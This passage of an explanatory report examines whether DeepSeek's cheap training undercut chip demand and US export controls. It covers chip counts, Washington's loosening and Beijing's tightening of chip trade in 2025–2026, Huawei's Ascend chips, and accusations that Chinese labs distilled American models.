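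Heim and Huang distinguished two effects of better methods. Under the access effect, smaller developers can afford a capability that only large ones could buy before. Under the performance effect, large developers can use the same methods to build something stronger on their bigger clusters. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and better methods cut that cost fourfold in a year. A lab with $25 million can now train an equally good model, while a lab with $100 million can do training that would have cost $400 million. If the larger lab values the stronger model enough to raise its budget to $300 million, it will buy three times as much hardware as before, even though it needs less for any given result.

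Amodei told ChinaTalk that this was the industry's normal pattern. He said costs had been falling roughly fourfold a year, while spending had risen faster because better models were worth so much. He compared V3 with American models trained six months to a year earlier, which at that rate should have cost two to four times as much. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and gave no costs for Anthropic's own models. DeepSeek's saving over Llama 405B, which Meta had released only five months before V3, was far larger than the trend predicts. But Llama was a dense model and not a good guide to the most efficient American work. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading US labs in software efficiency, which supports Amodei's account.

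Participants in the Shixiang session thought that DeepSeek's low costs came partly from following others. They compared AI progress to a series of steps, where a lab exploring the next step has to train many models to find a way up, while followers need about a tenth of the compute. They gave no calculation for the tenth, though Lambert used the same proportion for the cost of copying o1. If it is roughly right, followers' low costs depend on the spending of the labs that explore first, which still need their chips. The notes include the points that "R1 doesn't mean that future training costs will decrease" and that no company had enough compute. The notes don't name the speakers, whose views varied. One suggested that efficient models might run on cheaper, customised chips, which could hurt Nvidia even if demand for compute kept growing.

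Brundage based his argument on inference. He asked Schneider to imagine that everyone already had the best possible model in its smallest possible form. He said they would still want to run many copies at once, on cancer research as well as homework, and to generate hundreds of attempts at a hard problem and keep the best. He compared this to wanting an hour of Einstein's time instead of a minute. His argument shows that extra chips would be useful, but not how much anyone would pay for them.

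Inference also limits the savings from more efficient training. If companies spend 60 to 80 percent of their compute on serving models, as Heim and Huang estimated, cutting the rest to a quarter would reduce the total by only 15 to 30 percent. V3's design also made serving more efficient, so the possible saving was larger than that, though prices exaggerated it. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1 and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a gap Epoch AI attributed mostly to OpenAI's profit margin.

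Within days of the selloff, Patel and colleagues reported that use of DeepSeek's models was already affecting prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. They linked this to the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource when technology makes its use more efficient. In November 2026, Xinhua reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres. Demand had not collapsed as feared, but this doesn't prove that cheaper training caused the growth, because AI had also become far more capable. DeepSeek's own needs had apparently grown too, since Liang reportedly said that even his 2026 funding round could not pay for a model as large as the largest American ones.

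## Did DeepSeek's success show that export controls were failing?

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so the model's success showed that the 2022 rules had a large gap. In January and February 2025, ChinaTalk's writers and guests argued about whether it also showed that the later, tighter rules would fail, and most thought it didn't.

### The case against the controls

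Ritwik Gupta, the Berkeley researcher whose piece ChinaTalk ran alongside Xu's, argued that limits on hardware lose force as software improves, because better software gets more out of a weaker chip. He also argued that Nvidia has a reason to design a new chip just below each new limit. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) had supported this case with Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s. Like V3, Hunyuan-Large is a mixture of experts, and Tencent used free Microsoft software to split it across many chips.

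Hunyuan-Large is better evidence against the tightened rules than V3, because the H20 was still legal. But Gupta and colleagues wrote that the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, a figure they took from a hardware news site. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Heim wrote with Ashley Lin, gives the H100 6.7 times the H20's computational performance. At that ratio, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to train V3 in the same two months, or about a year with 2,048 of them. A company as rich as Tencent can pay for that, so the 2023 rules made training more expensive but did not prevent it.

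Gupta and colleagues also searched Tencent's published code for signs of the hardware. They could rule out AMD chips, gaming cards and older Nvidia models, but they could not distinguish an H20 from an H100, so the finding depends on Tencent's own account.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary published two days after Nvidia's share price fell, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Engineers who can't get more chips must use the ones they have efficiently, while American labs can be wasteful. Once China makes its own leading chips, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods. The commentary also pointed to a black market in chips and to Chinese companies' use of computers abroad.

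Nvidia's own argument was commercial. As Schneider put it to Amodei, the fewer chips Nvidia sells in China, the more customers Huawei gets.

### What V3 could and couldn't test

Heim and Huang replied that real restrictions began only in October 2023. Chinese companies were still using data centres with tens of thousands of chips bought earlier, while American companies were building centres for hundreds of thousands. They expected the rules to hurt Chinese companies when those older centres needed upgrading, or when a leading model needed 100,000 chips. If they were right, V3 came too early to show whether the 2023 rules would work. But a prediction about future effects can be used to excuse disappointing results for a long time.

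They also expected the controls to affect the whole industry more than any single training run. A lab may gather 2,000 chips for two months and still lack enough to serve a large number of users. On security, the controls do more to hinder mass surveillance, which needs many chips running all the time, than to prevent one person from misusing a model, which takes very few.

Brundage told Schneider that critics were confusing an imperfect policy with a counterproductive one. He said that if having fewer chips were an advantage, Washington should take chips away from American companies too, and that nobody at DeepSeek would choose to have half or a tenth of its current stock. Xu later told ChinaTalk that, according to the most reliable leak from Liang's meeting with Premier Li Qiang, Liang had asked for more chips.

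Brundage's argument shows that DeepSeek wanted chips and that the shortage hurt it, but not that the controls were good for the United States on balance. A shortage could hurt every Chinese lab now and still leave China stronger in ten years, if it led enough money and engineers to move to Chinese chipmakers. Brundage said he wasn't sure whether the rules had increased China's investment in its own chips. He preferred more targeted controls that would allow civilian uses, but thought they would require a better-staffed Commerce Department and perhaps trackers on chips.

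The evidence for Brookings' claim about scarcity is mixed. DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the H800's slowed connections, and Brundage accepted that the controls had made such efficiency more likely. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause. RAND answered that American labs also work constantly on efficiency, and that start-ups with little compute would lead the field if scarcity produced better research. That comparison is rough, since small start-ups also lack staff and data. A stronger objection is that DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs can use them on far more chips.

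### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

The highest estimate, 50,000 chips, came from Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Others repeated it but named different chips, so their figures don't independently confirm it. Heim and Huang wrote that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 H800s. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei corrected his earlier statement that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, explaining that the reported chips were a mix of Hopper models (H100s, H800s and H20s).

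The US had never allowed H100s into China, but Amodei told ChinaTalk that the estimate included about 10,000 of them, which someone must have smuggled in or bought through a shell company abroad. He stressed that DeepSeek had confirmed none of this, and Nvidia said the lab's work complied fully with the rules. In his essay, Amodei treated the mix of chips as a sign that the controls worked, because without them DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. But if the estimate was right, a fifth of the chips had reached DeepSeek despite a ban.

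The much lower count in the Shixiang notes, 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, would have required no smuggling.

A later figure fits Shixiang's lower count better than Patel's. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reported that Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 H100s, much of it added in the previous two months. If 40,000 of Patel's 50,000 chips had been H20s, his total would already have equalled about 16,000 H100s, compared with roughly 6,000 for the Shixiang count. Patel's number included chips DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, which could explain some of the difference. Liang also had a reason to make the lab sound short of chips, since he was explaining why it needed investors' money.

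According to ChinaTalk, Liang also said in the same leaked minutes that bigger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the minutes are accurate, this is the nearest thing to an admission that the lab used banned hardware. But the remark dates from 2026 and doesn't specify how many chips, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek had smuggled H100s when it trained V3. By 2026 Beijing was also restricting imports, so "noncompliant" could refer to American or Chinese rules.

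### What were the controls supposed to achieve?

Xu thought that people who declared the controls a failure were confusing tactics with strategy. Export controls are, in his view, a tactic that can be judged only against its purpose. He believed they had worked "reasonably well" at holding back Chinese AI and that Chinese labs would have gone much further without them, though he offered no evidence for how much further.

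The official reason for the export controls was military. Schneider told Brundage this was somewhat disingenuous, because the US also wanted to stay ahead economically. The controls look weak by the military standard. Schneider told Xu it was probably impossible to stop China's army from benefiting from AI, since the army would get chips before anyone else. The controls look better if the aim is to limit the total amount of AI work China can do.

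Amodei had the second aim in mind. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion, and that the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. On this view, DeepSeek's stock of chips isn't evidence that the controls failed, whichever count is right. The argument depends on his forecast that the most important systems will need millions of chips.

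He wanted to ban the H20 too, because training a reasoning model also involves inference, which the H20 does well. He was less worried about Chinese companies renting American chips, since the US can cut off that access immediately.

Amodei also thought that export controls could give American companies more time to work on safety. If the US and China are equally advanced, he argued, neither will want to slow down to make its systems safe, and American opponents of safety laws can say, correctly in his view, that China would jump ahead. The US can lengthen its lead by moving faster, which leaves less time for safety work, or by slowing China down. With a two-year lead, he said, American companies could perhaps spend six months making their systems safe.

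The companies would have to use those months for safety instead of competing with each other. Amodei answered that one law can bind all American companies, but no authority can bind both the US and China. He admitted the plan might be futile.

It also needs a long lead. Amodei himself judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. In late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind, so the American lead in released models was less than two years. The true lead may be longer because, as Heim and Huang pointed out, American labs keep some of their best work private. But a country eight months ahead would lose most of its lead by pausing for six months.

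### Washington loosened its rules and Beijing tightened its own

Amodei and Heim got the action they wanted on the H20 only briefly. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger Hopper chip. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that from January 2026 US officials reviewed each application separately, and that the government charged a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the United States.

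Few of the AI chips that the US approved for export to China had arrived by July 2026. EconoTimes (2026), in a report on the export approvals, describes congressional records that list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, marked "Approved, not shipped". In July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

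By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted companies to depend less on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries had gone to ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000). Later that month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and gave no reason.

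The tripled price supports Brundage's claim that Chinese companies want more American chips. It is poor evidence of what the American rules achieved, because Beijing caused much of the shortage in 2026.

Another purchase supports Gupta's view. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The cards are legal to export but weaker than the H200, so China's largest companies could apparently buy millions of chips if they accepted less powerful ones.

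### Did the controls help Huawei?

Amodei told ChinaTalk that Nvidia was probably right about Huawei over 10 to 15 years. He thought this hardly mattered, because the important contest would be over by 2030 at the latest. Xu was more concerned about software. Most AI developers depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, but DeepSeek's engineers had learned to program the chips at a lower level, with more direct control. If they did the same with Huawei's chips and shared the results, other developers would find it easier to leave Nvidia.

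Huawei was still far behind in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that its best chip, the Ascend 950, had about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year, and its chips would stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The main bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory. This weakens Nvidia's argument for the next few years, because more orders from Chinese customers can't help Huawei much if it lacks the memory to fill them.

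It also suggests that the American restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment have had more effect than the ban on any particular Nvidia chip, although China might have struggled to make advanced memory anyway. Both restrictions had gaps. RAND noted that news of the memory ban came out five months before it took effect, which let Chinese companies stockpile memory. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had also made hundreds of thousands of dies, the silicon at the core of a processor, for Huawei in violation of the rules.

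SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the lab still served most of its output on Western hardware. According to ChinaTalk's account of the 2026 minutes, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang said he was buying them mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry, and he was cautiously optimistic about training on them.

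### The compute gap in 2026

In 2024 Liang said the real gap with the United States was between imitation and originality. Two years later, according to the minutes Zhang saw, he told investors that the biggest gap "lies in resources". He reportedly estimated that a model as large as the biggest existing ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 Ascend 950s. By Epoch AI's comparison, 200,000 Ascends equal roughly 100,000 H100s, five times what DeepSeek said it had. Heim and Huang had predicted that the controls would seriously affect Chinese labs at about that scale.

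The newsletter writer Linas cautions that these figures are Liang's own claims. They fit the prediction, but the American rules are only one cause of the gap. A lack of money was another, since Liang said the funding round would not have paid for such a model. Beijing's import limits and Huawei's small output made the shortage worse.

### Distillation

Chinese labs can also make up for a lack of chips by distilling stronger American models. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. Amodei took no position on the accusation, but said distilled models often share the mannerisms of the originals and that a statistical test might detect this. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had stolen American technology.

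In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) noted that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

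Reuters quoted one unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Gupta's argument is somewhat weaker, because clever software on permitted chips would explain less of China's progress. But the controls would also be less effective than their supporters hoped, since a lab can collect a model's answers over the internet without importing chips.
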